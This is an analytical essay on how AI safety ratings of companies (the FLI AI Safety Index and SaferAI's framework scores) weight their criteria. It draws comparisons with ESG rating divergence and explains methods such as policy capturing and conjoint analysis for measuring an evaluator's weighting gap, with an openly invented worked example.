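Public ratings reveal very little about how panel members weigh the evidence, even though a panel grades several companies on the same criteria at about the same time and the grades differ widely. Those features make the ratings seem a better source of revealed weights than METR's reviews. Readers can still use the grades to work out which rankings depend on the weights.

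### How the AI Safety Index is made

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Each indicator is a topic on which the institute gathers facts about a company, such as its rewards for outsiders who find flaws or its protection of whistleblowers. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey. xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not.

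Seven outside experts, most of them academics, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so that reviewers could emphasise what they considered most critical. It averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight to get an overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

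Each of the six domains carries a sixth of the weight, but each contains between four and ten indicators. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four on safety frameworks would make up 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing would make up 1.7%.

Equal treatment would also let a company gain more from pledges and questionnaires than from letting outsiders check its models. The two indicators that cover outside testing before release and independent review of the company's own evaluations would together carry 5.6% of the total weight. Five others, which record whether a company has joined voluntary schemes, endorsed a statement on superintelligence or answered the institute's survey, would carry 8.3%. The reviewers were free to correct this, and at least one dismissed some companies' signed commitments as "generic and used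 only as a reference".

### The Summer 2026 results

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
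| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The scores use American grade points, in which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Each company gets the highest grade whose value its score reaches, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

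Letter grades can exaggerate small changes and hide larger differences. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI a score of 2.31 and a C+. Its score later fell by 0.03 points, which lowered its grade to a C. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose scores are 0.27 points apart.

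### Reweighting the domains

A reader who disagrees with the equal domain weights can try others, but some rankings will stay the same. Google DeepMind has a higher letter grade than Meta in all six domains, so it ranks higher under any weights. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is almost as hard to reverse, because OpenAI scores higher only in risk assessment, and by too little to earn a higher letter grade. If the other five domains shared the remaining weight equally, risk assessment would need more than half of the total weight for OpenAI to rank above Anthropic.

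Meta's lead over Z.ai is less secure. Z.ai did better on current harms, with a C- (1.7) against Meta's D- (0.7). On the other five domains, Meta averages 1.12 and Z.ai 0.34. If current harms has weight *w* and the other five share the rest equally, the two companies tie when

1.7*w* + 0.34(1 − *w*) = 0.7*w* + 1.12(1 − *w*)

This gives *w* = 0.78 / 1.78, or about 44%. Above that, Z.ai overtakes Meta.

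The 44% is approximate because it uses the minimum score for each letter grade, and the actual domain scores may be higher. A C-, for example, could be anything from 1.7 to just under 2.0. Given the published overall scores of 1.32 and 0.88, the tie must fall between about 38% and 49%. The institute gives current harms a weight of 17%, so a reader would have to give them far more weight than the institute does to reach a tie, though some people surely do.

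xAI's rank also depends heavily on the current harms domain, which it failed after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. Without that domain, the letter grades would put xAI fifth instead of seventh, although the unpublished decimals could reverse this. The scores of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud differ by only 0.01, so their order means almost nothing.

These calculations show how the ranking changes with a reader's choice of domain weights, but not how the seven reviewers used the indicators inside each domain, where they made the main judgements.

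### Why the indicator weights stay hidden

The index's 54 domain grades, nine for each of six domains, are not enough to estimate all 37 weights, because each grade depends only on the indicators in its own domain. Information sharing has ten indicators and nine grades, so infinitely many sets of weights could fit the grades perfectly. Current harms has nine indicators and nine grades, so some set of weights would usually match the grades exactly, even if the reviewers had used no consistent weights, and no company would be left to test it on.

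The weights are hard to infer even in the four domains with only four or six indicators. The institute gives reviewers facts about most indicators, not numerical scores, so a researcher would first have to score the facts and might score them differently from the reviewers. Companies that do well on one indicator also tend to do well on others. Suppose the three leading companies all have thorough outside tests and generous rewards for finding flaws, and the other six have neither. A reviewer who cared only about the tests would give the same grades as one who cared only about the rewards.

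Readers can't infer an indicator's weight from the scores when every company performs alike on it. None of the nine companies had run human uplift trials, which measure how much AI increases people's ability to cause harm, on the models the panel judged. One reviewer called this "a big threat vector". It may have lowered every company's grade, but it can't explain the differences between their grades.

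An average grade also doesn't show whether the reviewers agreed. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a former employee from criticising Meta. Suppose one reviewer considers only the policy and gives a C (2.0), while another considers only the record and gives an F (0). Their average is 1.0. Two reviewers who weighed policy and record equally would each give a D (1.0), so their average would be the same.

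Comparing editions doesn't reveal the weights either. Between winter and summer, Meta's overall score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, but its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. The institute also added two indicators to that domain, on safety incidents and military use, a new reviewer joined the panel, and Meta's record changed. Any of these changes could have lowered the grade.

The reviewers' comments help somewhat, but they describe only how reviewers say they weigh the evidence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, complained on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies had abandoned commitments to release new systems only with adequate safety measures. He evidently thinks this matters, but nobody outside the institute can check how much it affected his grades. To measure that, researchers would need each reviewer's grades for many cases whose features vary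 independently, as in policy capturing.

### Halo effects

A reviewer who admires a company may grade it generously on everything, including areas where its record is poor. Psychologists call this the halo effect. If it affected the ratings, a company with a high grade in one domain would tend to have high grades in the others.

In the index, companies' grades in five of the domains rise and fall closely together. When letters are converted to grade points, the correlations among these domains run from 0.85 to 0.97, where 1 would mean the grades moved exactly together. The current harms domain is the exception, with correlations of only 0.60 to 0.79 with the others. Four of its nine indicators are benchmark results, which leave less room for a reviewer's general impression of a company to affect the grade.

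Honest grading could produce the same pattern. The other five domains depend heavily on what a company publishes, and a company with a large safety team can probably produce good documents on all of them. The reviewers also did not grade on general impressions alone. They gave Anthropic, which they rated highest overall, a D+ for existential safety, and they gave Z.ai a C- for current harms despite failing it in three other domains.

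Comparing the grades that different reviewers gave the same company is the way to tell a halo effect from real quality. If one reviewer grades Anthropic higher than her colleagues do in every domain, but grades other companies much as they do, her general view of Anthropic is probably affecting her judgement. Only the institute has the data for this comparison.

### SaferAI's fixed weights

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, assessed 12 companies for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers looked only at the companies' safety frameworks, which set out how developers promise to manage severe risks, and not at research papers, test results or news reports.

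The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion gets 0% if the framework does not mention it, 50% if the framework addresses it moderately, and 100% if the framework meets the highest possible standard, with four other steps in between. They weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was, took the weighted average for each of four dimensions, and averaged the four equally. For some criteria they used the higher of two scores, since a company can sometimes achieve the same thing in different ways.

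Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, an Emirati company, with 24%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. These scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic has since published a new version of its framework, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

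Because the weights and scores are public, a reader can trace every result. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, the reverse of their order in the AI Safety Index. This is partly due to a criterion on whether the company describes how much risk it will accept. Meta got 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it aims to prevent, while Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. SaferAI also scores promises about what a company "may" do lower than promises about what it will do, and Google DeepMind's framework contains many "may" promises.

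The table gives the scores of three companies on the four dimensions.

| Dimension | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 22% | 23% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 21% | 27% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 27% | 20% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 12% | 15% |

In SaferAI's rating, Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta only on risk treatment, which covers security, safeguards and monitoring. If the weight of that dimension rose from 25% to more than about 32%, and the other dimensions shared the rest, Google DeepMind would move ahead of Meta. The order of the two companies is therefore much more sensitive to weights in this rating than in the AI Safety Index.

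A change in a rater's method can also look like a change in a company. SaferAI's first round, in October 2024, covered all public documents, including research, and Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta. The later round covered only frameworks, and Semafor reported in July 2025 that Meta had gained serious ground and overtaken Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of safety research, so it may have lost its lead partly because SaferAI stopped counting that research.

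### Why sustainability ratings disagree

Investors have dealt with conflicting environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings for much longer than with conflicting ratings of AI companies. Several agencies rate companies' ESG records, and investors use the ratings to choose shares. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six such ratings for the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, against about 0.99 for credit ratings, which predict whether a borrower will repay.

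"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" distinguishes three sources of disagreement between rating agencies. Scope is what an agency covers. For example, one may count lobbying and another may not. Measurement is how an agency assesses a topic. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. Weight is how much each topic counts towards the total.

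To separate the three, Berg and colleagues sorted 709 indicators from the six agencies into 64 categories, such as water use and product safety, and calculated each agency's score for each company in each category. They then used regression to estimate how much weight each agency gave each category. The sample of 924 companies was large enough to do this even for dozens of categories. With the estimated weights, the category scores explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the agencies' overall ratings.

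Finally, they compared the agencies in pairs. They attributed to scope any difference that came from categories only one of the two agencies covered. For the categories both covered, they applied the same weights to each agency's scores, so that any remaining difference had to come from measurement. They attributed the rest of the disagreement to weight. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. A second method made scope as important as measurement, but weight's share was still small.

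The agencies' weights differed a lot but contributed little to the disagreement between their ratings. KLD's three most important categories were climate risk, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's were diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. A likely reason is that an agency tends to give a company similar scores across categories, so shifting weight between them changes the total very little. For S&P Global, a tenth of the categories were enough to explain three-quarters of the rating.

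This similarity is partly a halo effect, which the researchers could test for because they had several raters for every company. The company and the category together explained 47% of the variation in category scores. Adding which agency had rated the company raised this to 62%. So about 15% of the variation came from an agency's tendency to score a particular company high or low across categories.

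Berg and colleagues suggest that this may happen because an agency assigns each analyst to a company instead of a topic, so the analyst's general opinion of the company affects every score. They also learned from S&P Global that some agencies won't give a company a good score on a question it leaves blank, however good its record. The second explanation may be relevant to AI. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey hold the top five places in its index. Answering is one of the indicators and gives reviewers more evidence to credit, but companies with better practices may also be more willing to answer.

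### Splitting the disagreement about AI companies

The same split can't give percentages for AI safety ratings, because the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's paper have only five companies in common. The split can still help explain why their ratings of Google DeepMind and Meta differ.

The order differs partly because the ratings differ in scope. SaferAI covers roughly one of the index's six domains, and Google DeepMind also leads Meta in the other five. Stelling and colleagues attribute the different order to their focus on explicit commitments.

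But the two raters also disagreed about safety frameworks, so scope can't be the whole explanation. For that domain, the index uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators and SaferAI supplied the underlying evidence, but the panel did its own grading. In the winter edition, which came out at about the same time as SaferAI's paper, the panel gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+. That put Google DeepMind less than 0.4 grade points from Anthropic and more than 0.6 ahead of Meta.

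No choice of weights could produce that pattern from SaferAI's four scores. Google DeepMind leads Meta only on risk treatment, where it is 7 points ahead of Meta but 14 behind Anthropic. Shifting weight to any other dimension removes its lead over Meta. So the panel and SaferAI must have disagreed about how well the companies did on at least some of the same dimensions, which is a difference in measurement. They may also have used different weights. This assumes that both judged the same versions of the frameworks and that a gap in grade points means roughly the same as a gap in percentages.

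By July the panel had narrowed the gap to a C for Google DeepMind and a C- for Meta, after both companies had revised their frameworks. Its reviewers also made some of the same observations as SaferAI, praising Meta's "strong threat modeling" and criticising Google DeepMind for unclear authority over safety decisions. The two raters may therefore agree on many of the facts but differ on what score each fact deserves.

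If AI ratings resemble ESG ratings, getting raters to agree on weights would do little to make their results agree. The weighting gap still matters, because it is the difference between one evaluator's stated and revealed weights, whereas the 6% figure measures how much of the disagreement between agencies comes from different weights. Two evaluators could agree on every company's grade and both be wrong about the weights behind those grades.

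### The case for discretion and the case for fixed weights

Discretion lets reviewers respond to things that nobody anticipated when the criteria were written, and treat one failure as decisive. Under SaferAI's formula, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA both score 16%, although xAI gets only 5% for risk treatment and NVIDIA's lowest score is 11%. xAI's better scores for identifying and analysing risks make up for the weakness. Under the institute's system, a reviewer who thinks a framework is worthless without specific safeguards could still fail xAI.

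Fixed criteria are also easier to exploit. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well by defining its danger thresholds clearly but setting them too high to be useful. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings, arguing that it would make an imperfect measure permanent, encourage companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones.

Fixed weights make ratings easier to check and compare over time. SaferAI publishes a score, supporting quotations and reasons for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact judgement it disputes. The company can also calculate how much a particular improvement would raise its score. A company with a D+ from the institute's panel gets recommendations but isn't told how much each would raise its grade. Because the panel may change its emphasis between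 editions, a company's grade can also change even if its practices stay the same.

Fixed weights still depend on the judgement of whoever chooses them. SaferAI's researchers chose theirs according to their own view of what matters, and they admit that reasonable people could score the same passage differently. Other experts might weight governance above risk treatment for equally good reasons. Fixed weights do let readers see the choice and try a different one.

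Raters could combine the approaches. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024) proposes seven criteria and 21 indicators, with a grade from A to F for each criterion. Graders could apply the rubric through surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts grade separately, read one another's reasons and then revise their grades. The Future of Life Institute could also keep its reviewers' discretion but ask each reviewer to state weights in advance, and later publish the grades without names. Researchers could then compare the weights reviewers stated with how they graded.

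### What companies dispute

Some companies contest the evidence behind the grades. The institute's material on military use includes American allegations that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have supported the Chinese military, which both companies deny. Some reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its technology and an air strike that hit a school in Iran. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Better information about the strike might establish what happened, but reviewers could still disagree about whether Anthropic's red lines are in the right place.

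According to the institute, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI, so they would presumably object to a rating that devotes a whole domain to existential safety. The company also disclaims responsibility for how military customers deploy its systems. If a reader who shares Mistral's doubts removes the existential safety domain and averages the other five, Mistral still comes last. Its failing grades for current harms and governance do not depend on whether advanced AI could threaten humanity.

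A better defence for Mistral would be that the panel had little evidence about it. The company has not published a safety framework, although it promised one at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and it did not answer the survey. Its grade may therefore reflect its practices less accurately than Anthropic's does.

### Ratings built on disclosure

The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company lacks a safety practice or just hasn't disclosed it. It also can't verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It leaves out some important practices, such as investment in protecting model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose enough about them. SaferAI's rating will similarly be too low for a company with strong internal practices but a short framework, and too high for one that breaks detailed promises. xAI, for instance,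 released Grok 4 without the test results its draft framework had led outsiders to expect.

A company's failure to publish a safety framework is stronger evidence of carelessness when careful companies usually publish one. Suppose 90% of careless companies publish no framework, compared with 30% of careful ones. A careless company is then three times as likely to publish nothing, so a missing framework is fairly strong evidence. But if companies in some country mostly report to regulators instead of the public, perhaps 80% of the careful ones publish nothing either. The ratio then falls to about 1.1, and a missing framework is very weak evidence.

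Companies in China make fewer voluntary commitments, possibly because regulators there expect different things of them, so the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. It says that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment, but still recommends that all three publish full frameworks.

The reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. When they graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found too little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. A lack of reports is weak evidence of good treatment, since employees who fear retaliation may never complain. All three companies still failed the domain, but because the grades are averages, readers can't tell how much the more generous reading raised them.

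## Methods for measuring the weighting gap

To measure an evaluator's weighting gap, a researcher needs the evaluator's own account of how much each criterion counts and the evaluator's verdicts on cases whose features vary independently. An error in either the account or the verdicts can look like a gap. Public grades are not enough to infer an evaluator's weights, because panels publish only averages and because a company that is strong on one indicator tends to be strong on others.

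### Asking evaluators for their weights

The quickest method is to have the evaluator rank the criteria. A ranking doesn't show how much more one criterion matters than another, so the researcher has to use a convention to turn it into weights. One convention, the rank order centroid, averages every set of weights that fits the ranking. With five criteria it assigns about 46%, 26%, 16%, 9% and 4%, even if the evaluator thinks the top two are almost equally important.

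Asking an evaluator to divide 100 points among the criteria gives numerical weights directly. It forces her to make trade-offs and lets her give a criterion zero. The instructions can also affect the weights. *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods* (Bottomley and Doyle, 2001) tested three versions of a similar task: rating every criterion from 0 to 100, setting the most important at 100 and scaling the rest down, or setting the least important at 10 and scaling the rest up. In the best-worst method, which Rezaei (2026) reviews in *Best-Worst Method*, the evaluator picks the most and least important criteria and compares each of the others with both. Five criteria take seven comparisons, and the researcher can check whether they are consistent.

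All these methods share the problem that the question "How important are outside tests?" has no definite answer until the evaluator knows which tests she is comparing. She may care enormously about the difference between no testing and a month of testing, but hardly at all about the difference between 18 days and 20. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, argue that this is why importance weights have no mathematical definition.

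In swing weighting, the evaluator imagines a file that is at its worst on every criterion and picks the criterion she would most like to move from worst to best. She gives that improvement 100 points and scores the others relative to it. The researcher then divides each score by the total to get the weights. If the range between worst and best on a criterion shrinks, its weight should shrink too.

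People adjust their weights far too little when the range changes. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reviews experiments that measured the adjustment on an index where 0 means none and 1 means fully correct. In one experiment, direct questions about importance scored 0.12 and swing weighting scored 0.62. The trade-off method, in which people adjust one option until it is exactly as good as another, scored between 0.63 and 0.78. Parnell and Trainor, who taught swing weighting at West Point, found that students said they understood it and then went back to judging general importance.

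Monat gives an example of the damage. A buyer puts 70% of the weight on price and compares three cars that cost between $15,900 and $16,100. If the analyst stretches those prices over the full scale from 0 to 10 and keeps the weight at 70%, the cheapest car wins, even though it is no better than the others on anything else and the saving is trivial.

People kept weighting criteria by importance alone, so Parnell and Trainor developed the swing weight matrix, a grid in which people place each criterion by both its importance and the size of its range before weighting it. Monat considers it unnatural for people to account for range in their weights. He would set the ends of each scale at the best and worst values the decision maker can imagine, then use ordinary importance weights. Either approach can measure a weighting gap, provided that the stated and revealed weights refer to the same range.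 If a researcher asks how important a model's record in use is, but then varies that record only between three and six months, the mismatch in ranges will itself create a gap.

What a study measures also depends on when researchers ask evaluators for their weights. In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) had people make a series of choices and then report the weights they had used in those choices, not what mattered to them in general. This tests self-knowledge, whereas a developer preparing a safety case wants to know whether the criteria an evaluator announces in advance match her later verdicts. But an evaluator who has just announced her weights may rate the files to fit them. Researchers can limit this by collecting the stated weights several weeks earlier, or by asking half the evaluators before the ratings and half after.

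### Inferring weights from verdicts

In policy capturing, an evaluator rates many cases and the researcher uses regression to estimate how much each feature of a case affected the ratings. The cases are usually vignettes, because the researcher can choose their features so that no two are correlated.

Conjoint analysis, which comes from mathematical psychology and marketing, usually has people choose between cases instead of rating them. *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies* (Aguinis and Bradley, 2014) treats the two methods as virtually the same, but the difference has practical consequences for studying AI evaluators. A choice shows which file the evaluator prefers but not by how much, so researchers need more choices than ratings for the same precision. Auditors and reviewers judge one developer at a time, so rating is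 closer to their work, while investors choose between companies.

Cash and Oppenheimer inferred how much weight each participant gave to different attributes from only 14 choices. In each choice, the participant picked one of three imaginary homes, described by six attributes such as commuting time and size. A statistical model then estimated how much that person valued each level of each attribute. To calculate an attribute's revealed weight, the researchers took the difference in value between its best and worst levels and divided it by the sum of these differences across all six attributes.

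Fourteen choices are too few to estimate 30 values for one person. The model compensates by assuming that each participant somewhat resembles the others, and simulations suggested it needs at least about 200 participants. There are probably fewer than 200 outside reviewers of frontier AI safety cases. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) instead gave each participant 100 paired choices, enough to analyse each person separately. Cash and Oppenheimer object that such long tasks tire people and push them towards shortcuts they would not normally use.

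Paired choices may reveal preferences that people would be embarrassed to state if asked directly, according to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*. Few reviewers would want to admit that they trust a famous laboratory more than an obscure one when both present the same evidence.

The third source of revealed weights is regression on past decisions, which were real and had consequences. But researchers can't choose the cases, and there are few of them in AI. METR found the risk low every time it reviewed Anthropic's reports, and the AI Safety Index covers only nine companies. The features of real cases are also correlated. Suppose good outside tests add 24 points to a reviewer's rating, good developer tests add 8, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. Files with good developer tests will then score 20 points higher on average than the rest, because more of them also have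 good outside tests.

Regression can separate the two effects if there are enough cases. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends using the raw regression weight, which is the expected change in the rating when one feature changes by one unit and the others stay fixed. Other measures of importance change with the correlations between features, even if the judge rates cases in the same way. But the raw weight is estimated less precisely as the correlation rises, and at a correlation of 0.9 its margin of error is 2.3 times as wide as with independent features.

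### A worked example with 32 vignettes

Suppose a reviewer reads 32 short files, each summarising the evidence that a model is safe enough to release. All the numbers in this example are invented. None of the files includes a dangerous result, so they differ only in how much evidence they contain and where it comes from.

| Feature | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | Two days, with little access | 20 days, with full access |
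| Developer's tests | One benchmark | A wide range of tests |
| Record in use | Not yet released | A year without a major incident |
| Developer's reputation | Known for hiding problems | Known for candour |
| Clarity of argument | A list of results | Numbered claims, each with its evidence |

Five features with two versions each make 32 combinations, and the reviewer sees each one once. Aguinis and Bradley describe a published study with the same design, in which participants rated 32 job applicants. They recommend at least five vignettes for every feature, or 25 here.

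The reviewer rates her confidence in each model's safety from 0 to 100. The 16 files with strong outside tests average 62 and the 16 with weak ones average 38, so the effect of outside tests is 24 points. The other features cannot explain this difference, because each is strong in half the files in each group. The researcher calculates the other four effects in the same way. The five effects add up to 80 points, and each feature's revealed weight is its share of that total. The reviewer had earlier divided 100 points among the same five features.

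| Feature | Effect on rating | Revealed weight | Stated weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | 24 | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Developer's tests | 8 | 10% | 20% | +10 |
| Record in use | 20 | 25% | 15% | −10 |
| Developer's reputation | 16 | 20% | 0% | −20 |
| Clarity of argument | 12 | 15% | 25% | +10 |

To get a single figure, the researcher adds up the gaps without their signs and halves the sum:

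weighting gap = ½ × Σ |stated weight − revealed weight| = ½ × (10 + 10 + 10 + 20 + 10) = 30 points

The total is halved because each misplaced point counts twice, once on the feature where the reviewer put it and once on the feature where it belonged. She would have to move 30 of her 100 points to match her ratings, 20 to reputation and 10 to the record in use. A gap of 0 would mean that her points matched her ratings perfectly, and a gap of 100 would mean that she put all her points on features that had no effect on her ratings.

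A gap this large can reverse a comparison, as it did for Developers A and B. If one developer is strong only on the two kinds of test, and another only on its record, reputation and clarity, the first leads 60 to 40 under the stated weights and trails 40 to 60 under the revealed weights.

The reviewer's ratings also contain some noise. Suppose they scatter around the values predicted from the five effects with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each effect is the difference between two averages of 16 ratings, so its standard error is 10 × √(1/16 + 1/16), or about 3.5 points. The true effect of outside tests could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 31 points, and that of the developer's tests from 1 to 15. These ratings are not enough to conclude that outside tests matter more to her than the record in use, because the two estimated effects differ by only 4 points and the standard error of that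 difference is 5.

Each revealed weight has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The 20-point gap for reputation is five times that and almost certainly real, while the 10-point gaps are less certain. Noise also inflates the total gap, because the formula ignores the sign of each difference, so random errors can't cancel. A reviewer who knew her own weights perfectly would still show a total gap of about 8 points in this study. A measured gap of 30 is far above that, but a gap of 10 would not be evidence that a reviewer had misjudged her weights.

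Cash and Oppenheimer tested for the same problem by simulating people who followed their stated weights exactly. The stated and revealed weights predicted different choices in 6% to 7% of tasks for the simulated people, compared with 14% to 17% for real participants. So a good part of the disagreement that looked like poor self-knowledge would have appeared even if participants had known their own weights perfectly.

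Morris and colleagues instead measured the gap as the average absolute difference across all features, which gives 12 points in this example. Cash and Oppenheimer took logarithms of the weights before calculating the distance between the two sets, because weights that must add up to 100% cannot vary independently. Their method handles zeros badly. Zero has no logarithm, so they replaced it with 1%. For this reviewer their formula gives 0.61, and about three-quarters of the squared distance comes from the zero she gave to reputation. Replacing that zero with 0.1% instead would raise the result to 1.01. Evaluators who insist that reputation plays no part in their verdicts will produce such zeros, so the half-sum is safer for them.

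### How the result can mislead

The revealed weights depend on the range that the researcher chose. Suppose the strong version of the record in use had been six months without an incident instead of a year, and the reviewer values each month equally. The record's effect would fall from 20 points to 10, and its share from 25% to about 14%. She had stated 15%, so the gap for the record would nearly disappear and the total gap would fall from 30 to about 23, although nothing about the reviewer had changed. Researchers can guard against this by taking the ranges from real cases, showing them to the reviewer when she states her weights, and reporting them with the result.

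Values that are realistic on their own can combine into an implausible vignette. For example, a reviewer may not believe that outsiders spent 20 days testing a model that its own developer had barely examined. If the researcher drops the eight vignettes with that combination, the amounts of outside and developer testing become correlated, and the standard error for outside tests rises from 3.5 points to 5. Aguinis and Bradley suggest replacing implausible cases with more realistic ones, or building vignettes from values found in actual settings. Keeping a few implausible vignettes may be worthwhile for more precise estimates, but reviewers should be able to mark the ones they find unbelievable so that the researcher can repeat the analysis without them.

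The regression also assumes that the reviewer adds up weighted features, which she may not do. Suppose she has a minimum requirement and rates any file with weak outside tests 20, regardless of its other features. For files that meet the requirement, the other features have the same effects as before, starting from a rating of 30. The regression would then give outside tests 58% of the weight, which misleadingly suggests that other strengths could partly make up for weak outside tests. For a file with weak outside tests and everything else strong, the formula predicts a rating of 34 instead of the 20 she would give.

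Researchers can mistake a wrong model of people's choices for poor self-knowledge. They can catch this error by fitting several decision rules and comparing how well each predicts ratings it was not fitted to. Morris and colleagues did this for every participant, comparing the full weighted sum with six alternatives based on common shortcuts, such as using only one feature. The weighted sum best described only 40% of participants. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used it, so they may have made this error.

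One feature may also change the effect of another. For example, outside tests might add 34 points when the developer has a bad reputation and only 14 when it has a good one. The average would still be 24, which describes neither situation. Such interactions are harder to detect than simple effects. The 20-point difference here has a standard error of 7 points, twice that of a simple effect, so measuring it equally well would take four times as many ratings. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a conjoint study of infographics, uses the same rule of thumb.

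Interactions are worth measuring because they can explain a gap. The reviewer may say that reputation counts for nothing because she uses it only to judge whether the developer's tests are honest. If so, a good reputation should help much more when the developer has many tests. If it helps just as much with only one benchmark, her explanation is probably wrong.

Reviewers may also make inferences about features the vignettes leave out. A reviewer who reads that outsiders had full access may infer that the company is well run and rate it higher for that reason. The measured effect of outside tests would then include some of the effect of good management. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) deals with a similar inference in politics, where voters guess a candidate's party from other details. It asks people for their best guess about the missing feature,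 and an AI study could do the same. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) raises the related concern that people have limited attention, so results may depend on what the experiment makes salient. Five features on a single page are much easier to notice than the same five facts scattered through a 200-page risk report.

Fatigue makes ratings noisier and reviewers more likely to consider only one or two features. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) limits conjoint studies to six features partly for this reason. Researchers should show the files in a random order and compare the weights from early ratings with those from late ones. In a study with paired choices, they can include pairs in which one file is at least as good on every feature and check whether reviewers still choose it near the end.

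Brauner's paper presents a free research tool that uses a language model to turn each set of features into a short text. This could make vignettes read more like real safety cases, with much less work than writing them by hand. But clarity of argument is one of the five features, so if the model writes more fluently about strong evidence than about weak evidence, clarity and strength will be correlated again. To check for this, someone who does not know the intended features should rate the texts for clarity before any reviewer sees them.

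The best check on noise is to repeat some vignettes. Aguinis and Bradley recommend four or five duplicates, but Zhu and colleagues (2021) found that only 164 of 955 policy-capturing studies reported test-retest reliability, the correlation between a judge's ratings of the same cases on two occasions. The average in those 164 studies was 0.78. The reviewer in the example would also score about 0.78 if all her scatter were random, so the amount of noise invented for the example is realistic.

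Duplicates can also show that the formula is wrong. If the reviewer's ratings differ from the formula's by 10 points but she reproduces her own ratings to within 4, most of the difference isn't random. She is following some rule that the formula lacks, such as a minimum requirement.

In studies with paired choices, noise also makes effects look smaller than they are, because random answers pull every result towards an even split. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight prominent conjoint studies and found that the published results held up, but that much of the variation in people's answers was random. Their paper, *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, offers a correction. According to R-universe's *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, a page for software that applies the correction, one repeated task is enough to estimate it. If people give the same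 answer 75% of the time when they see a pair again, and their errors are random, the measured effects are about 71% of their true size. An equal reduction in all effects would leave one judge's shares unchanged, but the reduction would matter when comparing the size of an effect between careful and careless judges.

None of these checks shows that the weights apply outside the experiment. Aguinis and Bradley warn that people may respond differently to hypothetical cases than to real ones when the stakes are high. The researcher should set aside several real files, have the reviewer rate them, and see whether the weights from the vignettes predict her ratings. The developers' names must stay in the files so that the researcher can test the effect of reputation.

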